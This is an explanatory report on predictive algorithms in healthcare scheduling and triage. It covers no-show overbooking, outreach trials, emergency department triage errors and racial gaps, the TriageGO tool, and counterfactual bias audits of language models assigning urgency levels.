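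An attendance record reflects both a patient's choices and the clinic's failures to tell her about the appointment or offer one she could reach. Overbooking could lead to more absences, because a patient who once waited an hour in a shared slot may be less keen to return. Another absence would raise her predicted risk of non-attendance, making her more likely to be given a shared slot again. This feedback loop is plausible, but a simulated schedule can't show whether it happens.

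UCSF decided to use its model only for what Murray called "patient-positive" interventions, such as reminders, phone calls and rides to the clinic. It tried this in 12 departments, and no-shows fell by an average of 9%. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the comparison was with the year before, so something other than the support may account for part of the fall. Oikonomidi and colleagues excluded studies of this type from their review because attendance varies with the season and the year.

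### A weak model and a shared slot

The objections so far apply even to a model that predicts well, but many clinics have one that predicts poorly. Agovi and colleagues tested Epic's model on 92,457 adults at 12 community clinics of JPS Health Network, a Texas safety-net system that treats people whether or not they can pay. About 43% of the patients paid for themselves or relied on a charity care programme. The model had an AUC of 0.58, meaning that it gave an absentee a lower risk of non-attendance than an attender about 42% of the time.

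The predictions were also too high for patients whom the model rated high-risk and too low for those it rated low-risk. The calibration slope, which measures this spread and is 1 when the spread is right, was 0.41. If a prediction of 23% (the true average) is correct, a slope of 0.41 means that patients with a predicted risk of 40% really miss about 29% of their appointments.

This means that the two patients sharing a slot both attend 50% of the time, although the clinic expects 36%. If the clinic picked two patients at random, both would attend 59% of the time. Choosing by prediction has therefore cut clashes by 9 percentage points, rather than the 23 the clinic assumes. To get this modest reduction, the clinic has shifted the waiting from patients in general to those with a poor attendance record. At this level of accuracy, drawing lots for the shared slots looks like the better policy,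 because it treats everyone alike and leads to only modestly more clashes.

Calibration also differed by group. Predicted no-shows were about right for Hispanic patients, 5% too high for white patients and 14% too low for Black patients. For the remaining patients, who included Asian and Native American people and anyone with no recorded race, they were 27% too high, and the AUC was only 0.53. If a clinic overbooks based on these predictions, it puts Black patients in shared slots less often than an accurate model would, and the remaining patients more often. If it instead phones patients with a high predicted risk, Black patients get too few calls. A clinic can't assume that its own patients would face the 30% gap in Samorani and colleagues' simulation, or that they would face no gap.

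Agovi and colleagues tested the first version of the model for outreach rather than overbooking. When they applied the second version's definition of a no-show, the model's ranking improved, but its calibration got worse and its modest benefit for outreach disappeared.

Other models do much better. Alananzeh and colleagues built a model on local data that reached an AUC of 0.80, and the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 60% of all no-shows. But only 6.9% of patients missed their appointment, or 69 in every 1,000, and about 41 of those 69 were among the 200 with the highest predicted risk. The other 159 high-risk patients, almost four in five, attended. Predicted risks also topped out at about 30%, and two patients with a 30% risk who are booked into the same slot will both attend 49% of the time. Overbooking by prediction needs both an accurate model and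 a clinic where many patients miss appointments.

Published accuracy figures for no-show models are a poor guide to how well a model will perform in a clinic. Across 52 publications, they ranged from 52% to 99.44%. *Prediction without intervention* dismisses the highest figures on the grounds that nobody can predict human behaviour that well.

### Phone calls, transport and earlier dates

Clinics can also use the same score to choose which patients to help. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three randomised trials in which staff phoned the patients whom a model rated most likely to miss an appointment. The median reduction in no-shows was 39%. In one trial, a patient navigator, a staff member trained to help patients with problems that keep them from attending, cut no-shows by 45%. Extra text messages cut them by about 9%. The reviewers had high confidence in the figure for texts and moderate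 confidence in the other two.

Fewer no-shows does not always mean more patients seen. The phone calls probably did not increase attendance, perhaps because they led some patients to cancel or reschedule appointments they would otherwise have missed without notice. This frees the slot for somebody else but leaves the first patient without the visit.

MetroHealth, the Cleveland system that phones patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment is 15% or more, tested whether calls would also narrow gaps in attendance between groups. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial that added live calls to the usual automated reminders. Staff offered transport or a telehealth visit to people who said they couldn't travel. Attendance improved, especially among Black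 patients, according to Case Western Reserve University (2023), whose researchers took part. TechTarget's *AI Can Help Improve Clinical Attendance Among Minority Patients* reports that Black patients who received calls had a no-show rate 36% lower than Black patients who did not. Tarabichi attributed this to automated reminders missing people without reliable internet access, and to minority patients being more likely to pick up the phone.

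In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) tested phone calls to patients with a high predicted risk of missing an MRI scan at Zurich's university hospital. Staff called 274 patients and did not call another 460. The calls made almost no difference to the no-show rate, which was 21.9% among patients who were called and 22.0% among the rest.

In the group that staff called, 18.4% of the patients who answered missed the scan, compared with 26.7% of those who did not answer. People who answer the phone are probably better at keeping appointments anyway, and the calls made no difference to the group as a whole, so this gap is not good evidence that calls work when they get through. The same caution applies to TechTarget's 36% if "received" means "answered".

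The Zurich calls were also a weaker intervention than MetroHealth's. A scheduling coordinator rang patients once, reached 58% of them and reminded them of the date, but nobody offered a lift. In two of the trials that Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed, staff tried up to three times to reach patients. The Zurich model's AUC had also fallen from 0.65 to 0.61 before the trial began. Its most informative input, a missing reason for the appointment, had become much rarer by the time staff started calling. The trial was not fully randomised either, because high-risk patients whose names came up on days without calls went straight into the comparison group. The result is still hard to dismiss, because an overstretched clinic is more likely to manage one quick call than MetroHealth's version, and a quick call seems to achieve little.

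A clinic may not need a model to send reminders. Oikonomidi and colleagues cite an analysis in which texts to all patients cut no-shows by 25%, while texts targeted by a model cut them by 9%. The comparison puts the targeted texts at a disadvantage because they were a second reminder for people who had already received one. No trial had compared the two approaches directly. A model is more useful for rationing help that a clinic can't afford to give everyone, such as a patient navigator or a taxi.

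Outreach can also fail to help some patients. The navigator spoke English and Spanish, but the effect was statistically significant only for English speakers. It was significant for white and Black patients, but not for Hispanic or Asian patients, those on Medicaid or those without insurance. Some of these subgroups may have been too small to show an effect, but a health service that switches from overbooking to outreach still has to check who benefits.

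An earlier appointment might prevent more missed visits than a reminder. Medical Economics (2025) reported on a study in which the strongest predictor of non-attendance was the time between booking and the visit, and the risk was much higher when patients waited over 60 days. The researchers suggested that clinics give high-risk patients shorter waits, whereas overbooking lengthens their waits. Alananzeh and colleagues found only a small difference in booking time between patients who attended and those who did not, so earlier appointments may help at some clinics and not others.

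### The patients who could have used the slot

The best defence of overbooking is that it makes room for patients who would otherwise be turned away. As *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) explains, a clinic may turn a patient away because its schedule looks full, then have a doctor sitting idle because someone else didn't come. Outreach prevents only some of this waste. More than a fifth of the high-risk patients in Zurich missed their scan whether or not anyone called.

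The gain from overbooking can be large. If the two patients with a true 40% risk each have their own slot, the doctor is busy for an average of 1.2 of the 2 slots. If they share one, the clinic can give the other to a third patient. Without overbooking, that patient might wait another month, and this wait is harder to notice than a delay at the clinic. There is a 36% chance that both patients sharing a slot will attend, in which case one waits half an hour and the session runs late. Most people would think a half-hour wait worthwhile if it meant somebody else was seen a month sooner, particularly if that person might have cancer.

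Evidence from working clinics is thin. Oikonomidi and colleagues found three controlled studies of overbooking based on predicted non-attendance and judged its effect on attendance uncertain. In *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center*, Parente, Salvatore and colleagues (2018) found that overbooking at an imaging centre in Naples raised hourly revenue by about 15%. Patients waited about 6 minutes longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Overbooking can also strain staff.

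The defence of overbooking justifies filling empty slots, but not giving the resulting waits to the patients with the worst attendance records, because everyone on the waiting list benefits. A clinic could spread these waits more widely by using a lottery or the race-aware objective, or by asking for volunteers.

A trial at a Veterans Affairs endoscopy clinic in Los Angeles used a model to find appointments in the next two weeks with a no-show risk above 45%. Researchers then offered other patients a place in the same half-day, with no fixed time. These patients would be seen within two weeks instead of the usual wait of over 30 days, but they risked a long wait on the day, or a new date if the clinic became too busy. Mark Reid, one of the researchers, said in Healio's *Predictive overbooking improves endoscopy scheduling* (2016) that the shorter wait for an appointment could allow doctors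 to find dangerous polyps sooner.

May, Reid and colleagues used the scheme partly to increase the use of endoscopy among minority patients, who have historically had fewer of these examinations. The odds of accepting an extra place were about twice as high for Black patients as for white patients. Sessions ran about half an hour longer on days with extra patients. Patients with poor attendance records kept their original appointments, and those who risked a long wait had agreed to it in exchange for an earlier examination.

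## Predicted severity and the patients ranked too low

A patient who shares a clinic slot may wait half an hour. In an emergency department, a patient whom a nurse or a model ranks too low can bleed internally or have an infection spread during the same wait. Hospitals use software to predict how sick patients are, partly to prevent this. But "how sick" can mean several things, and a patient may belong near the front of the queue by one definition and near the back by another.

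### Severity, urgency, need and use of resources

Severity is how much harm the illness is likely to do. Urgency is how much each extra minute of waiting harms the patient, the c in the cμ rule. Need is how much the patient's health or comfort could improve with care. Expected use of resources is how much work the patient is likely to make for the hospital. The four often go together, but a patient can be high on one and low on another, as these hypothetical patients show.

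| Patient | Severity | Urgency | Need | Use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with diabetes and dangerously low blood sugar | High | High | High | Low: glucose, a meal and observation |
| Woman with advanced cancer who will run out of her usual tablets tomorrow | High | Low today | High, but a prescription meets it | Low |
| Woman with gallstones whose pain has eased | Moderate | Low | High: an operation would cure her | High: blood tests, a scan and later surgery |
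| Frail man who is well but can't safely go home alone | Low | Low | High, though not for hospital treatment | High: a bed for several days |

A queue ordered by how many resources each patient needs would put a man with low blood sugar near the back, even though he can't wait. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) avoids this by having the nurse check for danger before counting resources, but this works only if the nurse recognises the danger.

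### The outcome a model learns from

A severity model learns from past patients' records, using a recorded event as a proxy for illness. If a sick patient never had that event, the model treats her as not sick and learns to rank similar patients low.

The best-known example comes from outside emergency care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to find patients with complex conditions and offer them extra help. The product scored patients by the predicted cost of their care. Because of unequal access, the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have increased the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate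 cost predictions would not have helped, because the spending was unequal.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new outcome to predict that combined cost with health. This change cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

Emergency department models more often predict hospital admission, which is a closer measure of illness than spending is. But admission is a doctor's decision, and *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how readily they admit patients. A doctor may send a sick patient home because treatment worked within hours, because the wards are full or because the doctor underestimated the illness. A doctor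 may also admit someone who is not ill, such as the frail man in the table.

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups come in with the same complaint, and 40 in each group are ill enough to need a bed. Doctors admit all 40 in one group but only 30 in the other. A model trained on these admissions that can tell the groups apart will predict a risk of 40% for the first and 30% for the second. If level 3 starts at a predicted risk of 33%, the second group drops to level 4. The model would look perfectly calibrated in both groups, because its developers would check its predictions against the same admissions.

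If none of the model's inputs distinguish the groups, it gives everyone a risk of 35% and puts them all at level 3. Leaving out race can therefore help, as long as other inputs aren't proxies for it.

Each of the usual outcomes leaves out some patients who are ill:

| Outcome the model predicts | Ill patients it may rank too low |
|---|---|
| Spending | Those who got less care than their illness called for |
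| Hospital admission | Those whom doctors treat and discharge quickly, or wrongly send home |
| Intensive care or death in hospital | Those in severe pain or at risk of disability but not of dying, and those whom prompt treatment kept out of intensive care |
| Emergency surgery | Those whose illness needs drugs rather than an operation |
| The level that past nurses chose | Those whom nurses tended to underrate |

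A model trained on past outcomes can underestimate the risk to patients who need prompt treatment. Past patients with a certain pattern of symptoms may have stayed out of intensive care only because nurses rushed them through. The model could then rate that pattern as low risk, and a department that relied on the model would stop rushing new patients with the same symptoms.

### How often nurses choose the wrong level

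A triage model should be compared with nurses working without one. Sax and colleagues audited 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote rules for judging whether a patient's triage level was right, based on what happened next. For example, a level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if she later needed a ventilator or a drug on a list of critical medications, and as overtriaged if she used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians who reviewed 200 random records without seeing the rules' results reached the same result 96% of the time.

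By this standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. They overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged 3.3%. The researchers considered only about a third of the undertriage, or roughly 1.1% of all visits, serious enough to call meaningful.

The results look worse for the sickest patients. Nurses placed only 66% of those who needed a critical intervention at level 1 or 2. Those ranked too low included patients with septic shock at level 3 and patients with strokes at level 4. Nurses did better with patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, placing 86% of them at level 1 or 2.

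The man with low blood sugar is a common case. The audit counted some level 3 patients as undertriaged because they received an urgent drug, and about half of these patients had received concentrated glucose. More than half of those given glucose were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes drugs that can push blood sugar too low. The audit couldn't fully separate missed illness from later deterioration, so some may have been fine at triage and become ill after hours without food. In either case, software could alert the nurse to these drugs without predicting anything, and the alert could prompt a blood sugar check or a sandwich.

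Nurses also made more errors with some groups than others. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and neighbourhood, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients. Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged Black patients in about 40 of every 1,000 visits and white patients in about 31. Black men had a 41% higher risk than white women. Undertriage did not differ significantly between white patients and Hispanic or Asian patients, and it was slightly less common among people whose first language was not English. Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage, so nurses seem to have misjudged their urgency more often in both directions.

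The audit also relies on a proxy, because it infers what patients needed from the care they received. If doctors order fewer tests for a Black woman with chest pain than for an equally ill white woman, the audit may count the Black woman as overtriaged. If they miss her heart attack, it may record no undertriage. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found American hospitals have often given Black and Hispanic patients less intensive care. The true gap could therefore be wider than 18.5%.

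The audit also covers only one health system and an older version of ESI. It does not measure how the 2023 version, which added guidance on bias, affects these errors.

### Symptoms that patients have to describe

Peitzman and colleagues examined 297,355 adult visits to one urban academic emergency department, where nurses sent patients to separate areas by acuity. Black patients had 24% lower odds than white patients of starting in the high-acuity area, and Hispanic patients had 13% lower odds, after adjustment for age, sex, arrival by ambulance and how the visit ended.

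Milder illness might explain some of that. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that unequal access to health care confounds such comparisons. Someone without a regular doctor may bring a minor problem to the emergency department, and the nurse would then be right to assign a less urgent level.

Peitzman and colleagues partly answer this by also looking only at patients who finished their visit in the high-acuity area. Among these, Black patients had 47% higher odds of having started in a less urgent area, and Hispanic patients had 27% higher odds. Milder illness is a poor explanation for these differences, since all of these patients ended up in the area for the sickest.

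The gaps appeared for chest pain, breathlessness and other pain, where the nurse depends on the patient's own account, but not for conditions that triggered a fixed protocol. Nurses sent everyone with a stroke alert or a major heart attack to the high-acuity area. There was also no significant gap for fever, low blood pressure or confusion, but some of these estimates were very imprecise. For confusion, the data were consistent with Black patients having anywhere from less than half to two and a half times the odds of white patients.

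### What undertriage costs in minutes

A wrong triage level matters only if it changes the patient's care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in 5,929 patients from the same 21 departments. All had one of three conditions that can kill quickly: subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or STEMI (a type of major heart attack).

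Nurses placed 39% of the patients with brain haemorrhage, 30% of those with aortic dissection and 16% of those with heart attacks at level 3. Brain haemorrhage and aortic dissection are hard to recognise. Fewer than half of the patients with a haemorrhage gave headache as a main complaint, and fewer than half of those with a dissection gave chest pain.

| Adjusted time from arrival, in minutes | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged | Delay |
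|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage: order for a CT scan | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Brain haemorrhage: order for blood pressure drugs | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a CT scan | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| Aortic dissection: order for a beta blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| Aortic dissection: whole stay in the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |

The delays in ordering drugs come from the results section because the abstract swaps the two figures. The longest drug delay may not be the most harmful, because the evidence for lowering blood pressure soon after a brain haemorrhage is limited. The extra hour that patients with aortic dissection spend in the department is more worrying, because they are waiting for transfer or admission to definitive care. When the tear is near the heart, earlier studies put the risk of death at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms start.

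For heart attacks, undertriage made a difference of less than a minute. Every department in the study had a protocol for triage nurses to arrange a rapid electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Staff ordered it within five minutes regardless of the patient's triage level. This is the best evidence here that a hospital can protect some patients without ranking them more accurately, by giving everyone with certain symptoms the same quick test before their place in the queue matters.

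No similar test covers every dangerous illness, and giving everyone with a headache a CT scan would overwhelm a radiology department. The order of the queue still matters for the remaining patients, and a model might improve it.

### An AI triage tool at three departments

One such model, TriageGO, came out of Johns Hopkins University. Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared patient flow before and after its introduction at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a financial follow-up, describes how the tool works.

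When a patient arrives, the tool takes her age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. Race is not among these inputs, and neither is the nurse's own choice of level. Models trained separately for each site then estimate her risk of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision on where she goes next
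- admission to hospital

The tool converts these risks into a recommended level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. For all other patients, the risk of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short written explanation, and may accept or reject it.

This changes what the lower levels mean, because the tool, unlike ESI, doesn't count tests. If it predicts that the woman with gallstones will probably go home tonight, it may recommend level 4 instead of level 3, even though her illness and the work she creates for the department haven't changed. The doubts about admission as a training outcome therefore apply mainly to patients at levels 3 to 5, about three-quarters of those in the study.

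The study compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The figures for levels 1 and 2 and for patients who left early come from subtracting counts that Levin and colleagues report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
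| Left before staff decided where they should go next | 1,940 (2.3%) | 1,985 (2.2%) |
| Median stay, excluding those who left | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and after adjustment the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the reduction to the tool. They argue that shorter stays made room for the additional patients. The share of patients who gave up and left hardly changed, which is some reassurance that the new order did not drive people away.

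The comparison had no control group. The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. The 180 days before and after also fell in opposite halves of the year, so one period at each site included more of the winter than the other. The staggered dates reduce this problem but don't remove it.

The researchers have a financial interest in the tool. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson helped to develop it and, like Johns Hopkins, are entitled to royalties. Both work for Danaher Diagnostics, whose parent company, Danaher, also owns Radiometer, which sells the tool. Andrew Taylor, who led the original study, and his colleague Rohit Sangal report research funding from Beckman Coulter, another Danaher company. These ties make independent replication more important, though they don't make the results wrong.

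### The patients moved down

The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, the largest change in the table. If the mix of patients stayed the same, about 10,500 people received a less urgent level than they would have had before. Even if all the additional visits were by patients with minor problems, and the rest of the mix was unchanged, the number is about 4,500.

They did not necessarily wait longer, because patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to the fast track. The woman with gallstones might see a clinician sooner there than in the level 3 queue. She would be worse off if the fast track had closed for the night, or if its staff sent her back to the main queue because she needed an ultrasound. Whether she has been deprioritised depends on the waits at each level in her department when she arrives.

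She also needs the prediction to be right. As a safeguard, the tool assigns level 4 or 5 only when a patient's predicted risks of critical care and emergency surgery are below their thresholds. Still, a small error rate would be hard to see in the overall figures. If 0.5% of 10,500 patients were seriously ill, about 50 people would be affected in six months, too few to change the median stay across some 90,000 patients.

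A webinar notice promoting the tool, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, advertised "Safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". That number is the relative fall in the share of visits assigned to level 3, from 48.8% to 39.7%, and doesn't measure patient outcomes. The notice also cites a 17.3% shorter time to care for critically ill patients. If that is right, it is a real benefit, but to different patients from those who were moved down.

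To judge safety, researchers would need to know which patients were reclassified. A before-and-after comparison can't identify them because nobody recorded which level a nurse would have chosen without the tool. A hospital could find out by asking nurses to enter a provisional level before they see the recommendation. It could then follow everyone whom the tool moved from level 3 to level 4 and count how many returned within days, went into intensive care or died. Doing this separately by race, language and insurance would show whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

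### Would algorithms make triage fairer?

Replacing some of nurses' judgement with an algorithm should narrow the gaps in triage if three assumptions hold. The first is that human triage is unequal, at least partly because of nurses' judgement. The second is that the algorithm applies one rule to everybody and doesn't absorb the old inequality from its data. The third is that nurses follow its advice equally for all patients.

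Good evidence shows that human triage is unequal. Besides the two audits, a study covered in the Yale Daily News article *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines* found inequality at Yale New Haven Hospital, part of the health system that later supplied the data on the AI tool. It therefore isn't reasonable to defend human triage by comparing the tool with an impartial nurse.

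It is less certain how much of the inequality comes from nurses' judgement. Peitzman and colleagues' results support the view that some of it does, since the gaps appeared where there was most room for judgement and not where a protocol decided. But Hazar Khidir, a co-author of the Yale study, told the newspaper, "It's not just a triage nurse being racist toward a patient." She also pointed to structural problems. If a patient waits longer because her hospital is short of interpreters, a better estimate of her risk won't fix that shortage.

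Whether applying one rule to everybody is enough to make triage fair depends on where the rule comes from. In a study of 1.4 million emergency encounters, Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) tested a coded version of ESI's written rules. The program follows those rules as written and isn't trained to predict an outcome, so it can't learn from past admissions to give some patients lower priority. Its fairness is evidence for applying written rules consistently, but doesn't by itself show that a model that derives its own rules from hospital records would be fair.

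Learned models need separate evidence because past decisions can shape them. Hinson acknowledged to ED Management that if a model learns from years of decisions that favoured one group, "we can expect that the algorithm will make similarly biased decisions". TriageGO reduces this risk by learning from what happened to patients rather than from the levels nurses gave them. Biased judgement can distort triage levels more easily than intensive care or death. Admission, the outcome that sorts patients between levels 3 and 5, is also easier to distort than those two outcomes.

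The model's inputs can also reflect inequality. A patient who has rarely seen a doctor has fewer medical problems on record, so she may look healthier than she is. Missing problem records appear to have little effect on predictions of this kind, but each hospital can check this in its own data. The main complaint depends on what the nurse writes down. If a nurse records "chest pain" for one patient and "anxiety" for another with similar symptoms, the model gives them different risks before anyone has considered a recommendation.

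The old gaps could also return if nurses can reject the tool's advice. Suppose the tool recommends level 4 for two patients with the same pain, and the nurse moves one up to level 3 because his account convinces her. If she does this more often for white patients, the final levels are unequal although the recommendations were not. But without that discretion, she couldn't correct the tool's mistakes, such as a low ranking for the woman whose stroke doesn't show in her vital signs. A hospital can let nurses keep their discretion and publish how often they raise or lower a patient's priority, and for which groups of patients.

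The most direct evidence on the whole argument comes from *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), which examined equity after the tool was introduced at several sites. The webinar notice summarises the finding as more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups". Ashour and colleagues judged the study to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it compared periods before and after the introduction with no control group. Three of its seven authors listed an affiliation with Beckman Coulter.

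The case for algorithms is therefore plausible, but stronger for some algorithms than for others. A coded rule or a protocol removes discretion without learning from old decisions. A learned model may find dangerous illness that the written rules miss, but only if its developers choose the outcome well and then check which patients it ranks lowest. Sax's team has worked on learned models and has a stake in their success. AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes the team's use of more than six million visits to develop models that predict critical illness, admission and suitability for the fast track.

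### Accurate ranking and projected equity

Ashour and colleagues' October 2026 review gives the broadest estimate of how well learned models rank patients. They pooled four studies of models that predict critical care or deterioration in adults and obtained an AUC of 0.874. Conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797 in the same studies.

That is a substantial improvement in ranking, but the studies differed widely. The reviewers expect a model in a new setting to have an AUC between 0.803 and 0.922. They assessed 14 studies of prediction models for risk of bias and rated only one as low risk, six as high and seven as unclear. The weaknesses were usually in the analysis, including a lack of testing at other hospitals.

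The reviewers then projected the effect of such models over 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions, a department would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and escalate 45 to 120 more who could have waited. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, there would be three or four false alarms for each additional critically ill patient found. Most people would accept that trade, although how long the false alarms delay other patients depends on how full the waiting room is. The projection differs from what happened at Yale New Haven, where the share of patients at levels 1 and 2 fell after the tool arrived. A department's choice of thresholds determines whether it escalates more patients or fewer.

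Their equity figures are also projections rather than observed outcomes. From the few published results for separate groups, and assuming that 2.5% of patients are critically ill, the reviewers calculated how many missed cases a model might prevent among some racial and ethnic minorities and among people with limited English. The calculation relies heavily on Hinson and colleagues' before-and-after results, so anyone who cites both as evidence that AI triage is fairer is largely counting the same patients twice.

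## Language models that judge urgency from a patient's description

TriageGO and similar tools estimate severity from a fixed list of inputs, such as age, pulse and main complaint. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learns from huge amounts of writing to predict which words come next. Because it works from ordinary text, a hospital can give it a nurse's typed note or a patient's own message and ask for a triage level.

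Language models are attractive for triage because patients describe illness in sentences. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) points out that the models can interpret those sentences and apply written definitions of each urgency category without special training. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that language models also performed better than conventional machine learning when data were missing or differed from the training data.

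### From a sentence to a level

In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) instructed a language model to act as an experienced triage nurse, defined the five ESI levels and asked for a number with a short justification. The patient's complaint, vital signs, age, race and gender followed. A language model splits all this text into small pieces and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. If "3" has a probability of 48% and "2" has 46%, the model will usually answer 3, but changing a few words anywhere in the text could make 2 more likely. The justification came after the number in Zhang's format, so it can't show how the model chose that number.

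Unlike a model built on a fixed list of vital signs, a language model can be influenced by anything in the patient's note, including her name, the hostel where she sleeps, her lack of insurance, her dialect, or her remark that she is probably wasting everyone's time. Some of these details may help to show how ill she is, but others should not affect how urgent her case is judged to be.

### The counterfactual test

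Researchers use counterfactual tests to look for unwanted effects. They change one detail of a patient's identity, keep the clinical facts the same, and count how often the urgency level changes.

The vignette (a short written case) for the woman with gallstones might describe Margaret, a 60-year-old female with six hours of pain under her right ribs, a pulse of 96 and a temperature of 37.8°C. If a model assigns level 3 to this case, but level 2 when "Margaret" is changed to "Martin" and "female" to "male", it has rated the woman one level less urgent than the man. The comparison doesn't show which level is right, because the model may have undertriaged Margaret or overtriaged Martin.

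One pair of descriptions that differ only in the patient's sex doesn't show bias, since some models give different answers to the same text. Researchers need to test many pairs, rerun the same text unchanged, and count separately how often the model rates the woman as less urgent and how often it rates the man as less urgent. If it rates the woman as less urgent in 60 of 1,000 pairs and the man in another 60, the model is unreliable but favours neither. If the split is 100 to 20, it favours men.

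The test makes sense only for details that shouldn't affect urgency, but age, sex and pregnancy sometimes should affect it. Lower abdominal pain in a 25-year-old woman could come from an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill, so a model that always ranked her the same as a man with the same pain would be dangerous.

A model that passes the test by treating two versions of a note alike when only the name differs may still treat patients with the same illness differently, because they describe their symptoms differently. One woman may report pain that spreads to her shoulder after fatty meals and a fever since last night. Another may say that her stomach is bad again and she feels rough. Swapping the name in either note would not reveal that the second woman waits longer.

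### Swapping women and men

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran the test on 9,346 pairs of vignettes. They took complaints, vital signs, medications, ages and genders from the records of a Boston emergency department and added invented first names, because the records contain none. They excluded 22 vignettes with sex-linked complaints from the comparison. Five models assigned an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level to each version under four sets of instructions, which produced 374,275 answers.

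| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with the woman lower, per pair with the man lower | Pairs with different levels after removal of name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (could be chance) | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (could be chance) | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

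The last column casts doubt on Young and Matthews's conclusion that all five models are sensitive to gender. They based it on every figure in the first column being above the 5% they had allowed for random variation. But removing the name, age and gender should leave the two versions of a vignette identical, so any remaining differences probably come from inconsistency between runs. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, that inconsistency is about as large as the supposed effect of gender, or larger. Young and Matthews ran identical text twice only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 levels changed.

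The direction of the changes is better evidence. Inconsistency alone would put women lower about as often as men, so it can't explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15. In 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek would put the woman lower about 82 times and the man lower about 38 times, a net disadvantage to women in 44 pairs. Gemini's net figure is about 17. In an earlier French study of over 150,000 emergency admissions, cited by Young and Matthews, a model gave less severe scores about 2.1% more often when the patient appeared as female. That effect looks similar in size.

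The gap was much larger for chest pain than on average. DeepSeek gave the woman a lower urgency level in 91 pairs and the man a lower one in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83. Differences between the sexes in the likely causes of chest pain might justify some of this gap, and the audit didn't test which version's urgency level was right. But women with heart attacks already wait longer for assessment than men, so a hospital would need a good reason to accept software that ranks women lower. Gemini's ratio also rose with age, from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those aged 65 or over.

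Gender wasn't the main source of error. Even Gemini, the most accurate of the five models, matched the nurse's level in only 44.3% of vignettes. Gemini assigned level 1 to 1.6% of vignettes, while nurses assigned it to 16.8%. It put most of the level 1 patients it missed in level 2, where they would still be near the front of the queue.

### Phrases about language, housing and insurance

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The researchers took 352 real visits by children and added one phrase at a time, such as that the family needed an interpreter or had no insurance. They instructed the models to ignore such facts. They dropped one model for being inconsistent, because it gave the same answer in all five repeat runs for under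 4% of cases.

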